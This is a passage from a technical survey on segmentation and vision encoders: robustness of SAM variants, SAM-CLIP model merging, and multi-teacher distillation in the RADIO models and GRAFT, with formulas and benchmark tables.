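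SAM with GleSAM++ scores higher than unmodified SAM 2 throughout the table, so a newer repair method can help more than upgrading the base model by one generation. Part of this lead comes from training GleSAM++ on the same mixtures of image damage used in the test. GleSAM++ also improves SAM 2 much less than it improves SAM. On ECSSD, it raises SAM's score by 21.6 points and SAM 2's by 4.8. On COCO, it raises SAM's by 16.0 points and SAM 2's by 7.6.

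The models' ranking changes when the prompts are accurate boxes instead of clicks. At the most severe degradation level on ECSSD, SAM scores 70.7%, GleSAM++ 76.2% and the unrepaired SAM 2 78.5%. Applying the same repair to SAM 2 adds only 1.6 points, raising its score to 80.1%.

On real driving scenes with rain, fog and poor light, a better base model also helps more than repairing the old one. SAM scores 86.5%, RobustSAM 86.4%, GleSAM++ 87.9%, SAM 2 88.9% and GleSAM2++ 90.3%. The GleSAM++ repair adds about 1.4 points to either SAM or SAM 2, while switching from SAM to SAM 2 adds 2.4.

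Guo and colleagues report clear-image scores on ECSSD only for SAM and models based on it, so it is harder to tell whether SAM 2 is less affected by damage or simply more accurate on all images. A more accurate model can also be more affected by damage. Liu and colleagues found that larger CLIP models, though more accurate than smaller ones, are generally less steady under perturbation. In Meta's DINOv2 models, which learn from images without text, the larger one was steadier.

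The evidence favours starting with the strongest available model and adding a repair method if the images are badly damaged. SAM 3 could still benefit from one, since even ActiveSAM loses about a quarter of its score under severe noise. But Guo and colleagues did not take their repairs beyond SAM 2, where the gains had already shrunk.

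## SAM-CLIP, which merges the two models with all three techniques

Before SAM 3, an application that had to outline and name objects usually needed two image encoders, one from SAM and one from CLIP. *SAM-CLIP* (Wang, Vasu and colleagues, 2023), developed at Apple, uses multi-task training, continual learning and distillation to merge the two into a single encoder meant for phones and other small devices. The merged model kept most of SAM's and CLIP's abilities on ordinary photographs, but there is very little evidence on how it handles distribution shift.

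Training one model on both tasks from scratch would have required both original datasets, and CLIP's is private. It would also have taken at least as much computation as training the two models separately. The Apple team estimated that merging them took less than 10% of the data and computation used in the original training.

### Three stages of training

The merged encoder starts as a copy of SAM's ViT-B/16 encoder, which has 12 transformer layers. The team started from SAM rather than CLIP because SAM works on images 1,024 pixels wide, which existing CLIP encoders process inefficiently.

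SAM-CLIP adds a new CLIP head on top of this encoder. The head has three transformer layers, a pooling step that condenses the features of all the image's patches into one vector, and a small network that maps this vector into CLIP's embedding space. It makes the encoder about 25% larger. SAM's mask decoder serves as the other head. SAM's prompt encoder and CLIP's text encoder stay frozen, so the embeddings of class names don't change while the image encoder and CLIP head learn to match them.

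In the first stage, only the CLIP head trains. Its teacher is a larger CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 trained on the public DataComp-1B collection. Write f_θ for the merged encoder, h_CLIP for the head including pooling, and f_CLIP for the teacher's image encoder. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss is the cosine distance between them:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-h_{\text{CLIP}}(f_\theta(x))\cdot f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\right]$$

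The 40.6 million unlabelled images come from three web collections and ImageNet-21k. This stage lasts 20 epochs and follows the same reasoning as LP-FT, which is that an untrained head would change the encoder's features in unhelpful ways. To speed up this stage, the team copied SAM's last layer into each of the head's three transformer layers.

The encoder also has to change, because SAM's features contain little information about what things are. A linear classifier trained on them reaches only 41.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for one trained on the features of a CLIP model of similar size.

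The second stage therefore trains the encoder and both heads on a sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{SAM}},\qquad \lambda=10$$

The SAM loss uses a 5.7% sample of SAM's original training images, about 630,000 pictures. For an image x and a prompt g, a frozen copy of SAM produces a mask z, and the merged model has to reproduce it:

$$L_{\text{SAM}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,g)}\left[L_{\text{FD}}\big(h_{\text{SAM}}(f_\theta(x),\,e(g)),\,z\big)\right]$$

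Here h_SAM is the mask decoder, e is the prompt encoder, and L_FD combines the focal and Dice losses from SAM's original training. If the model assigns probability p to a pixel's correct label, the focal loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p. With the common choice γ = 2, a pixel at p = 0.5 adds about 160 times as much loss as one at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on uncertain pixels, many of them along outlines. The Dice loss measures how poorly the two masks overlap as a whole. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the Dice score is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2.

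Every training step uses 2,048 images for the CLIP loss and 32 for the SAM loss, with 32 masks per SAM image. No image contributes to both losses. The gradients from the two batches add up in the shared encoder before the optimiser updates the weights once. At these batch sizes, one pass through the CLIP images takes almost exactly as many steps as one pass through the SAM images.

The encoder and mask decoder train at a tenth of the CLIP head's learning rate to limit forgetting. The team planned 20 epochs but stopped after 16 because the ability the merged model inherited from SAM, measured on COCO, began to decline faster.

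A third stage freezes the encoder again and trains the CLIP head for three epochs on images up to 1,024 pixels wide. Both heads can then use the output of a single encoder pass over a large image.

### Where each technique comes in

SAM-CLIP uses multi-task training because it trains one encoder on the sum of two losses at every step. Distillation supplies the targets for both losses, CLIP's embeddings and SAM's masks, so the training needs no human labels. The training is also continual learning, because the encoder can already segment and has to acquire CLIP's skill without losing that ability. Replay, the low learning rate and training the head first are all meant to preserve it.

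In practice, the three techniques overlap almost completely in the term λL_SAM. It is the second task in the summed loss, it replays old data, and it is self-distillation, since the teacher is the encoder's own starting point. When the second stage begins, the merged model still produces the same masks as its teacher, so the term has little effect until the CLIP loss has changed the encoder's weights.

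Wang and colleagues at Apple did not remove these ingredients one at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether replaying SAM's images with the original masks would have worked as well as self-distillation, or whether self-distillation would have worked on the CLIP images alone. They didn't need to test the latter, because SAM's images are public and could be replayed.

They did vary the loss weight λ, which multiplies the SAM loss, trying 1, 10 and 100. As an invented example, suppose the CLIP loss pushes one of the encoder's parameters upwards with a force of 3, and the unweighted SAM loss pushes it downwards with a force of 0.5. With λ = 1 the net push is 2.5 upwards, the direction that reduces the CLIP loss. With λ = 10 it is 2 downwards. With λ = 100 it is 47 downwards, and the CLIP loss has almost no effect.

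The trials matched this expectation. With λ = 1, the model forgot more of SAM's segmentation. Both 10 and 100 preserved it fairly well, but 100 made it harder for the model to learn CLIP's skill, measured by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The team chose 10 and gave no scores for 1 or 100, so it is hard to tell how sharp the trade-off is between these widely spaced values.

### How much of SAM and CLIP survived

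The table compares SAM-CLIP with the original SAM and with a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B. Mask scores are mAP, with boxes from a separate object detector as prompts. Retrieval scores are the percentage of captions for which the right picture ranks first.

| Test | Original model | Original | SAM-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, COCO | SAM | 41.2 | 40.9 |
| Masks, LVIS | SAM | 36.8 | 35.0 |
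| ImageNet | CLIP | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | CLIP | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | CLIP | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| Retrieval, COCO | CLIP | 48.8 | 49.3 |

SAM-CLIP lost less than 1% of SAM's score on COCO and about 5% on LVIS. The COCO result is probably too favourable, because the team used COCO to choose λ and the stopping point. LVIS, which the team did not use for these choices, labels the same collection of photographs with over a thousand classes, many of them rare. Both tests use boxes as prompts, which are easier for SAM than clicks. For clicks, the paper shows only a few example pictures, in which the masks from SAM and SAM-CLIP look similar.

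Strictly speaking, only the two mask scores measure retention. SAM-CLIP did not start with the skills of the CLIP model in the table, but learned them from a larger teacher during the merger. The other four rows measure how well distillation transferred those skills. On these scores, the merged model is a good substitute for a CLIP of similar size, but this may be partly due to the teacher.

To test whether the merged encoder's features are more useful than SAM's or CLIP's, the team froze each encoder and trained new segmentation heads on top. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, the mIoU averaged over three kinds of head was 62.6% for SAM, 76.4% for CLIP and 78.8% for SAM-CLIP. SAM-CLIP beat CLIP by 4.3 points with the simplest head but by under 2 points with either of the more elaborate ones, which can make up for weaker features. On ImageNet, a linear classifier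 was slightly less accurate with SAM-CLIP's features than with CLIP's (80.5% against 81.3%).

### Why averaging the weights failed

It would take much less compute to distil CLIP into SAM without any protection against forgetting, then average the resulting weights with the original SAM's, as in WiSE-FT. The Apple team tried this with a CLIP ViT-B/16 as the teacher and ImageNet-21k as the training images. The more the average favoured the newly trained model, the better it classified and the worse it segmented. No mix scored above both 60% on ImageNet and 35 mAP on COCO, whereas SAM-CLIP scores 72.4% and 40.9 mAP.

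WiSE-FT worked well when CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet because the old and new models were both good at the same task. SAM can't classify images, so moving back towards its weights only weakens the new model's classification. The new model's training also did nothing to preserve SAM's masks. Twenty epochs of training for a different purpose may also have moved the weights too far for averaging to work, although the team did not test this.

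The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much forgetting SAM-CLIP avoided. Training without protection is one end of the range of mixes, so it too failed to reach both thresholds. If it exceeded 60% on ImageNet, as seems likely, it scored at most 35 on COCO. SAM-CLIP would then have recovered at least 95% of the loss:

$$\frac{40.9-35}{41.2-35}\approx 0.95$$

This is only an estimate because the unprotected model had a different teacher and fewer training images, but it is still good evidence that the full recipe prevents most of the forgetting.

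### A new skill: segmentation from text

SAM-CLIP can also label the pixels of an image from a list of class names, which neither SAM nor CLIP was trained to do. The user supplies names such as "dog" and "horse", and the text encoder embeds them. The CLIP head computes a feature vector for each patch of the image, and each patch gets the class whose text embedding is most similar to its vector. For an image 448 pixels wide, this gives a grid of 28 × 28 labels, which the program enlarges to full size.

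The CLIP loss trains only the pooled vector for the whole image. It never trains individual patches to match text, but the choice of pooling seems to help them do so. SAM-CLIP uses max-pooling, which keeps the highest value of each feature across all patches. If a feature that responds to dogs has the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 in four patches, max-pooling gives 0.9 and averaging gives about 0.33. A model with max-pooling therefore needs a high value in only one patch to match a teacher that responds strongly to the dog, and that patch is most naturally one that shows the dog. In SAM-CLIP's experiments, max-pooling worked better than averaging for both classification and segmentation.

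With the CLIP head alone, SAM-CLIP reached 60.6% mIoU on Pascal VOC, compared with 53.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It also scored highest on the other four datasets, though its scores there were much lower, down to 17.1% on ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

Using both heads raised the Pascal VOC score by 5.4 points to 66.0%. The CLIP head first produces a rough mask for each class. The program picks the one to three highest-confidence points in that mask and passes them, along with the mask, to SAM's prompt encoder. The mask decoder then draws a finer outline. This needs only one pass of the shared encoder. However, the two-head version also used images 1,024 pixels wide instead of 448, and there is no score for the CLIP head alone at the larger size, so some of the gain could come from the higher resolution.

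A simple pipeline of the two separate models did far worse, scoring 27.2%. SAM outlined everything in the image and CLIP then classified each piece, but SAM often cut objects into parts, and CLIP had trouble naming a part on its own. Other methods that combine separate models score much higher. In the results that Tran and Shen collected, Trident, which combines CLIP, SAM and a third vision model without any training, reaches 67.1%, and a similar method called ReME reaches 82.2%. Merging still has the advantage that a device has to store and run only one encoder.

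### How far SAM 3 has moved ahead

Methods built on SAM 3 now do much better than SAM-CLIP at this task. The scores are mIoU.

| Method | Pascal VOC | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| SAM-CLIP, CLIP head | 60.6 | 17.1 |
| SAM-CLIP, both heads | 66.0 | – |
| SAM 3 | 81.9 | 31.8 |
| ActiveSAM | 83.4 | 40.0 |
| CoCo-SAM3 | 86.8 | 38.3 |

On Pascal VOC, the best of these scores almost 21 points higher than SAM-CLIP's two-head version. On ADE20K, even SAM 3 without additions scores nearly twice as high as SAM-CLIP. COCO-Stuff, also in both sets of results, is less suitable for comparison. GroupViT, an older method, scores 24.3% in the Apple team's table and 15.3% in Tran and Shen's, so the two tables probably use different versions of the test.

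CoCo-SAM3, from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCo-SAM3*, divides the work much as SAM-CLIP does. Like ActiveSAM, it resolves overlaps between the masks that SAM 3 draws for different classes, but it does so by comparing features from the middle of SAM 3's image encoder with the embeddings of all the class names and their synonyms. A softmax over the classes turns these similarities into a probability π_c for each class c at each pixel. If P_c is the mask's probability at that pixel and z_c is SAM 3's score for whether the class appears in the image at all, the combined score is

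$$S_c=\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}+0.7\,\log\pi_c+z_c$$

Suppose a pixel of the sofa has mask probabilities of 0.80 for sofa and 0.85 for towel, so the masks alone would label it towel. If π is 0.7 for sofa and 0.2 for towel, and z is the same for both, the first two terms add up to 1.14 for sofa and 0.61 for towel, so the pixel is correctly labelled sofa. Across five datasets, this comparison between classes raised SAM 3's average from 53.3% to 60.4%, and adding synonyms raised it to 61.8%.

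The wording of class names also matters for ActiveSAM. Without the step that cleans up the names and adds related terms, its Pascal VOC score falls from 83.4% to 79.0%, below plain SAM 3's.

SAM 3 has a much larger encoder than SAM-CLIP, with 32 layers instead of 12, and was trained on masks paired with words, which SAM-CLIP was not. Its lead therefore does not show that SAM-CLIP's training method was poor. Chen and colleagues found that SAM 3 takes about 0.9 seconds per image on powerful graphics cards, so a smaller merged model could still be useful on a phone. But anyone who wants the most accurate text-prompted segmentation no longer has a reason to start from SAM-CLIP.

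### The single test under natural shift

The Apple team tested SAM-CLIP on only one of the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, which is the mildest. SAM-CLIP scored 63.2% there and the DataComp CLIP scored 65.6%. This 2.4-point gap is more than twice the 1.1-point gap on ImageNet itself, which looks like a loss of robustness.

Most of the contrast disappears when both models are given images of the same size. The main comparison used images 336 pixels wide for SAM-CLIP and 224 pixels wide for CLIP, because the larger size helps SAM-CLIP on ImageNet and harms CLIP. At 224 pixels, SAM-CLIP's accuracy is 71.7% on ImageNet and still 63.2% on ImageNet-V2, which differs from CLIP's by 1.8 and 2.4 points respectively.

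Some increase is also normal, since each point lost on ImageNet goes with a loss of about 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2 on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. The next table gives effective robustness calculated from that line, and includes a second CLIP ViT-B trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | Image width | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DataComp-1B | 224 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 4.2 |
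| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 4.6 |
| SAM-CLIP | 224 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 59.4 | 3.8 |
| SAM-CLIP | 336 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 3.0 |

At equal image size, SAM-CLIP has 0.4 points less effective robustness than the DataComp CLIP. The two ordinary CLIP models differ by the same amount, which is well within the sampling error on ImageNet-V2. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the merger made CLIP's skill less robust.

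SAM-CLIP's scores on the two tests also don't show that the merger was harmless. It learned from a larger model, a ViT-L/14, which may have raised both scores and hidden some damage. Isolating the effect of merging would require distilling the same teacher into the same network without the SAM loss and comparing the two students.

SAM-CLIP's training images add another complication, because its distillation included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come. In *AM-RADIO*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) tested this choice on a different student, distilled from CLIP and another vision model. The student reached 80.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after distillation on ImageNet-21k and 78.5% after distillation on DataComp-1B. They chose DataComp-1B for their own model, arguing that a zero-shot test on ImageNet is unfair if the student has trained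 on ImageNet's own images. If training on ImageNet-21k raised SAM-CLIP's accuracy more on ImageNet than on the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2, it would widen the gap between the two scores even if the merger did no harm.

### Robustness beyond ImageNet-V2

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not assess the robustness of their method. They report no results for either head on sketches, paintings, or blurred or noisy images. They also warn that the merged model may inherit biases from SAM and CLIP.

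No independent test seems to have filled this gap. One likely reason is that Apple has released neither the model's weights nor the code to run it, according to *SAM-CLIP*, a page by the computer-vision tools company Roboflow. Other researchers would first have to repeat the training, in which the Apple team made 39 passes over about 40 million images on up to 32 graphics processors.

The closest later evidence concerns DeCLIP, which also uses distillation to make CLIP better at segmentation and object detection. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) tested it on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. DeCLIP was more robust than the original CLIP and several methods based on it under nearly all of these corruptions. So distilling CLIP for detailed work on images doesn't have to make it less robust. But DeCLIP is trained differently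 from SAM-CLIP, so these results don't show how robust SAM-CLIP is.

Experiments on the parent models suggest that image corruption would harm SAM-CLIP's CLIP head more than its SAM head. Most single corruptions did little harm to SAM's masks, whereas segmentation methods that rely on CLIP to name objects lost well over half their score under severe noise. SAM-CLIP's naming ability comes from CLIP, and its training used no corrupted images. If it behaves like its parents, then in a noisy photograph it would still outline an object inside a given box fairly well but would often misname it. The version that uses both heads would be especially vulnerable, because its mask decoder works from points produced by the CLIP head.

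## Adding more teachers in the RADIO models and GRAFT

SAM-CLIP merged two models, while Nvidia's RADIO models distil three or four teachers into one image encoder. The first, AM-RADIO, learned from SAM, DINOv2 and DFN CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on filtered web data. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich et al., January 2026) replaced these with the newer SAM 3, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. RADIO students learn from all their teachers at once, so adding a teacher means repeating the joint training. GRAFT, published in October 2026, adds teachers one at a time and is designed to preserve what the student learned from the earlier ones.

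### One encoder with separate heads

A RADIO encoder divides an image into patches and computes one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Its teachers also produce summary and patch vectors, but of different lengths and with different meanings. The student therefore has two small networks, or heads, for each teacher. One translates the student's summary vector into the teacher's format, and the other translates its patch vectors. Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2026), in *RADIO1D*, write the loss for teacher t in this form:

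$$L_t=\ell_s\big(g^s_t(z_s),\,y^s_t\big)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_p\big(g^p_t(z_i),\,y^p_{t,i}\big),\qquad L=\sum_t\lambda_t L_t$$

Here z_s and z_i are the student's summary and patch vectors, y denotes the teacher's vectors, g the heads, and ℓ a distance such as the squared error. This is multi-task training in which every task is distillation, and it needs no labels. After training, a user can discard the heads and use the encoder's vectors directly, or keep the SAM head so that RADIO replaces SAM's encoder and SAM's decoder produces the masks.

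In SAM-CLIP, no image contributed to both losses. *RADIOv2.5* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this separation matters. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5% when all teachers processed the same images and 78.8% when the images were divided into four groups. Segmentation performance on ADE20K was almost the same either way. Dividing the images also gives each teacher fewer of them, so the difference in accuracy may come from the amount of supervision rather than from whether the teachers share images.

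### Balancing the teachers

How much each teacher counts in training depends on the scale of its features as well as its weight λ. *PHI-S* (Ranzinger, Barker and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard deviation of SAM's features is 191 times that of DFN CLIP's. If a student's typical error is a tenth of each teacher's standard deviation, its squared error is about 36,000 times as large for SAM. With equal weights, training then concentrates almost entirely on SAM.

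One remedy is to divide each feature channel by its own standard deviation. This puts the teachers on the same scale, but it also inflates channels in which a teacher hardly varies, and the student has to spend effort on them. PHI-S rotates the features before scaling them:

$$y'=\frac{1}{\varphi}\,H\,U^\top(y-\mu),\qquad \varphi=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}v_j}$$

μ is the mean of the teacher's features and C the number of channels. The matrix U^⊤ lines up the axes with the directions in which the features vary most, and v_j is the variance along each of these directions. H is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, so it spreads the variance evenly over the channels. If the variances are 9 and 1, both channels have a variance of 5 after the rotation, and dividing by √5 brings both to 1. All distances shrink by the same factor, so the direction that varied most still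 matters most. The transformation is also reversible, which lets the student's output return to the form that SAM's decoder expects.

The student reproduced 13% of DFN CLIP's variance and 86% of SAM's with the unbalanced loss, as estimated from Heinrich and colleagues' measurements. With PHI-S, it reproduced 59% and 81%. PHI-S therefore made the student much better at imitating DFN CLIP and slightly worse at imitating SAM.

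PHI-S's rotation contributes less than its common scale. Ranzinger and colleagues ranked ten losses and normalisations on a range of tasks, where 1 is the best rank. For a ViT-B/16 student, PHI-S had an average rank of 2.9. Dividing all of a teacher's features by a single number came next at 3.8, followed by AM-RADIO's original loss at 5.3 and plain squared error at 7.8.

*SigLino* (2025), which also trains one encoder with several teachers, reports that the PHI-S transformation could not be estimated accurately for one of DINOv3's auxiliary vectors, because that vector's values form several clusters. *UNIC* (2024) instead balances teachers by always keeping, for each image, the teacher that the student currently matches worst and randomly dropping some of the others.

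The summary vectors also needed balancing. Earlier RADIO models compared them by cosine distance, which ignores their length but not how widely their directions spread. A teacher's summary vectors tend to lie in a cone around their average direction, and a teacher with a wide cone produces larger errors and dominates the loss. Based on the figures in the C-RADIOv4 report, the typical angle to the average direction is about 48 degrees for SigLIP 2 and 85 degrees for DINOv3. C-RADIOv4 therefore divides the squared angle between student and teacher by the teacher's own average squared angle. Its larger version reaches 83.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for its SigLIP 2 teacher. C-RADIOv4 also changes the teachers and the image sizes, so it is unclear how much the new loss contributes.

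### Mode switching when the image size changes

Heinrich and colleagues found that AM-RADIO's zero-shot accuracy drops sharply when an image is enlarged beyond a width of about 512 pixels, although it still shows the same objects. Up to that size, the model's patch features resemble DINOv2's and reflect the content and depth of the scene. In larger images, they resemble SAM's, with sharp outlines and uniform areas inside them. Heinrich and colleagues call this change mode switching.

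This happened because CLIP and DINOv2 supervised the student on images 432 pixels wide, while SAM supervised it on images 1,024 pixels wide. The student never had to produce CLIP's features for a large image, so it could lower its loss by using image size to choose which teacher to imitate. Image size was a shortcut, like the water behind a sea turtle, that predicted the right answer throughout training but became misleading when someone wanted to classify a large photograph.

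The repair is to train the student with every teacher at every size, which takes some work because most teachers accept only one size:

- DINOv2 can process images of any size, so it needs no special treatment.
- CLIP receives a small version of the image while the student receives a large one. The program then shrinks the student's grid of features to match CLIP's.
- SAM needs images 1,024 pixels wide, and shrinking its features damages them. For small images, the team therefore combines several into a mosaic, runs SAM on it once and cuts the resulting features apart. One mosaic holds sixteen images 256 pixels wide.

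Training starts at 256 pixels, continues at 432, and ends with 432 and 1,024 together. With this schedule, zero-shot accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.2% and ADE20K segmentation from 50.0 to 52.8 mIoU. The new schedule also has 900,000 training steps instead of 600,000, which may account for some of the gain.

A more direct measure is how much the features of one image vary when its size changes. This variation was 0.357 for AM-RADIO and 0.102 for RADIOv2.5. It was 0.126 for DINOv2, the only teacher that works at many sizes, so the new training removed 110% of AM-RADIO's excess variation over DINOv2. The test used only a small set of natural images, but the difference between the two RADIO models is large.

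Both parts of the fix seem necessary. When Heinrich and colleagues trained a student with all the teachers but only on small images, it did not switch modes, but its accuracy still fell quickly as the images grew.

C-RADIOv4 goes further and trains at image sizes picked at random from ten widths between 128 and 1,152 pixels. Its zero-shot accuracy is highest at 1,024 pixels, where AM-RADIO's had already collapsed. On ADE20K, its score rises from 55.2 mIoU at 512 pixels to 57.7 at 1,536, which is larger than any image in its training. The ADE20K scores come from a linear classifier on top of the frozen features, so they show that the features remain useful at the new size, though they may change.

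A student can avoid copying some of its teacher's faults if training makes them unpredictable, as C-RADIOv4 shows. Many vision models produce noise at fixed positions, such as the border of the image, and a student can learn to reproduce it. During training, C-RADIOv4 and each of its teachers receive slightly shifted versions of the same image, and the loss compares only the parts that overlap. The student has no information about where a patch lay in the teacher's version, so it cannot predict noise that depends on position. In the published examples, C-RADIOv4's features lack the stray speckles found in DINOv3's.

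### Which teacher helps which task

Extra teachers may not all be worth having. In *Swiss Army Knife*, Lu, Cao and Wang (2025) compared DINOv2, CLIP and SAM as teachers on five tasks from PASCAL-Context, a set of everyday photographs. Their student (SAK) has a shared encoder and a small side branch for each teacher, which adds less than 5% to the encoder's parameters. For each task, a router learns how to weight the shared features and those from each branch.

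The team first distils the teachers on ImageNet photographs, then trains on the five tasks while the teachers continue to supervise the branches. The table gives results for ViT-B models. The body parts task is to label the parts of people's bodies, and the boundaries task is to find the edges of objects. Surface angle is the error in estimating which way a surface faces, so lower is better.

| Teachers | Segmentation | Body parts | Main object | Surface angle | Boundaries |
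|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 65.3 | 84.4 | 13.98 | 70.4 |
| DINOv2 | 79.1 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 14.07 | 71.1 |
| CLIP | 80.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 14.41 | 70.6 |
| SAM | 63.5 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 13.95 | 73.3 |
| DINOv2, CLIP | 81.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 14.16 | 72.6 |
| All three | 81.7 | 72.4 | 84.9 | 14.05 | 73.2 |

CLIP is the best single teacher for segmentation, DINOv2 for body parts and SAM for the other three tasks. Using SAM alone lowers the segmentation score by 13 points because it was never trained on the names of objects. Combining all three teachers beats the best single one by 1.5 points on segmentation and 2.8 on body parts. On the other three tasks, the combination comes close to SAM alone but does not beat it. Its main benefit is that one model does well on every task.

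Training a student only to match all three teachers does not achieve this. Lu and colleagues trained such a student without the branches and compared it with the best original teacher for each task. The student did slightly better on the main object and surface angles, but about 7% worse on body parts and 6% worse on boundaries.

The branches raised the average cosine similarity between the student's and teachers' features from 0.33 to 0.87, but this closer imitation was not enough to improve results. Adding up the branches' features gave slightly worse results overall than having no branches, and results improved only when the router could choose among the branches. Continuing to supervise the student with the teachers during the second stage also helped, raising segmentation from 80.5 to 81.7 mIoU.

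SAM's value as a teacher has also been disputed in the RADIO line. Ranzinger and colleagues found little evidence that SAM improved any of AM-RADIO's scores. Heinrich and colleagues repeated the test after balancing the teachers and introducing the mosaics, and found that SAM added 1.1 points on ADE20K and almost nothing to classification. For C-RADIOv4, SAM 3 improved none of the selected benchmarks, but the team included it so that C-RADIOv4 could replace SAM 3's encoder.

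### Few tests on shifted images

Lu and colleagues use "robust" to mean that their student copes with less training data and works at different model sizes. With a quarter of the PASCAL-Context training images, it scored 4.0% below separate models trained on all of them, while the next best method scored 7.4% below. This comparison used ordinary test images, so it did not measure robustness to distribution shift.

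They did make one pair of altered pictures, using an image generator to turn cats into dogs of the same shape and pose, so the correct outlines stayed the same and only the labels changed. CLIP missed the smallest animals, and DINOv2 confused the heads of the cats and dogs. These errors illustrate how the teachers differ, but two pictures are too few to show how often such errors occur.

The evaluations of RADIOv2.5 and C-RADIOv4 cover classification, segmentation, 3D structure and vision-language tasks. C-RADIOv4's training includes DAMP, which multiplies the model's weights by random noise to make it more robust. But C-RADIOv4's reported results don't include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A or corrupted images, so they don't show whether DAMP worked.

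Replacing SAM 3's encoder with C-RADIOv4 provides the nearest evidence on a shift in content. On SAM 3's own benchmark, which tests both finding and outlining objects from text, the replacement keeps 83% of the original score on average. It keeps 97% and 91% on two parts made up mostly of natural images, but 71% on sports equipment and 64% on a part called "wiki_common". The encoder seems to imitate SAM 3 well on familiar photographs and much less well elsewhere. Some of these categories may also require finer distinctions, so unfamiliar images may not explain the whole drop.

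The closest experiment on ImageNet's shifted versions has only one teacher. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) distils DINOv2 with a method called Proteus, using ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, whereas DINOv2 itself was trained on 142 million. All models below received a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The last column is an error score, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error |
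|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 83.4 | 50.5 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 42.8 |
| Proteus, ViT-B | 84.9 | 51.0 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 38.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L (teacher) | 86.3 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 31.4 |

Proteus nearly equals the DINOv2 model of its own size on sketches and renditions, and does better on corrupted images. It trails that model by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A, perhaps because ImageNet offers too little variety. It trails its actual teacher by 11 points on ImageNet-R and 19 on ImageNet-A. Distillation from a model like DINOv2 can thus pass on much of its robustness even when the training images are all photographs. It is unknown whether this still holds when SAM 3 and SigLIP 2 are also teachers of the same encoder.

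Joint distillation also does not protect features from later training. In RADIO1D, Heinrich and colleagues fine-tuned C-RADIOv4 as part of a model that answers questions about images. A measure of how strongly the features at different positions are related fell from 0.281 to 0.035, and the orderly features that C-RADIOv4 had learned from DINOv3 became scattered. The model still answered questions well, so the lost structure was apparently of little use for that task, but its loss could harm segmentation with the same encoder.

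### GRAFT: a frozen student in place of the old teachers

If a developer has trained a student on three teachers and wants to add a fourth, joint training requires running all four. *GRAFT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the old teachers are no longer available. The previous student has already learned from them, so a frozen copy of it can take their place.

Let E be the shared encoder and H_j the head for teacher j. In round k, the student's output for teacher j is

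$$s_j^{(k)}=H_j^{(k)}\big(E^{(k)}(x)\big)$$

The new student starts from the previous one's weights and trains on this loss:

$$L^{(k)}=d\big(s_k^{(k)},\,T_k(x)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\lambda_j\,d\big(s_j^{(k)},\,s_j^{(k-1)}\big)$$

The first term trains it to match the outputs of the new teacher, T_k. The second, self-distillation, penalises any change in the outputs of the old heads. From the second round on, each round needs two frozen networks, however many teachers came before. If ten teachers arrived one by one, repeating joint training each time would take 55 teachers in total, counting repeats, while GRAFT would need 19 frozen networks.

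The disadvantage is that errors can accumulate, because each round distils the student from a model that was itself distilled, without the original teacher to correct them.

GRAFT has two further parts, which are meant to reduce conflict between teachers. The first gives each teacher its own readout token, an extra vector that enters the encoder together with the image patches and gathers information about the whole image:

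$$[\tilde c_1,\dots,\tilde c_k,\,Z]=E^{(k)}\big([c_1,\dots,c_k,\,v(x)]\big)$$

Here v(x) stands for the patches before the encoder and Z for the patches after it. The head for teacher j receives its own token c̃_j and the shared patches Z. With a single summary vector, the same numbers would have to serve both a teacher that describes scenes in words and one that estimates body poses. According to *RADSeg* (2025), RADIO already uses a separate summary token for each teacher.

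The second part is a relational loss for teachers that connect images with text. Like ZSCL and GIFT, it matches the teacher's image-text similarities instead of its image embeddings, but GRAFT uses this to learn a new skill as well as to preserve an old one. With t for the text embeddings, ŝ for the teacher's image embedding, s for the student's, and τ for a temperature that controls how sharp the probabilities are, the loss is

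$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat s^\top t}{\tau_t}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s^\top t}{\tau_s}\right)\right)$$

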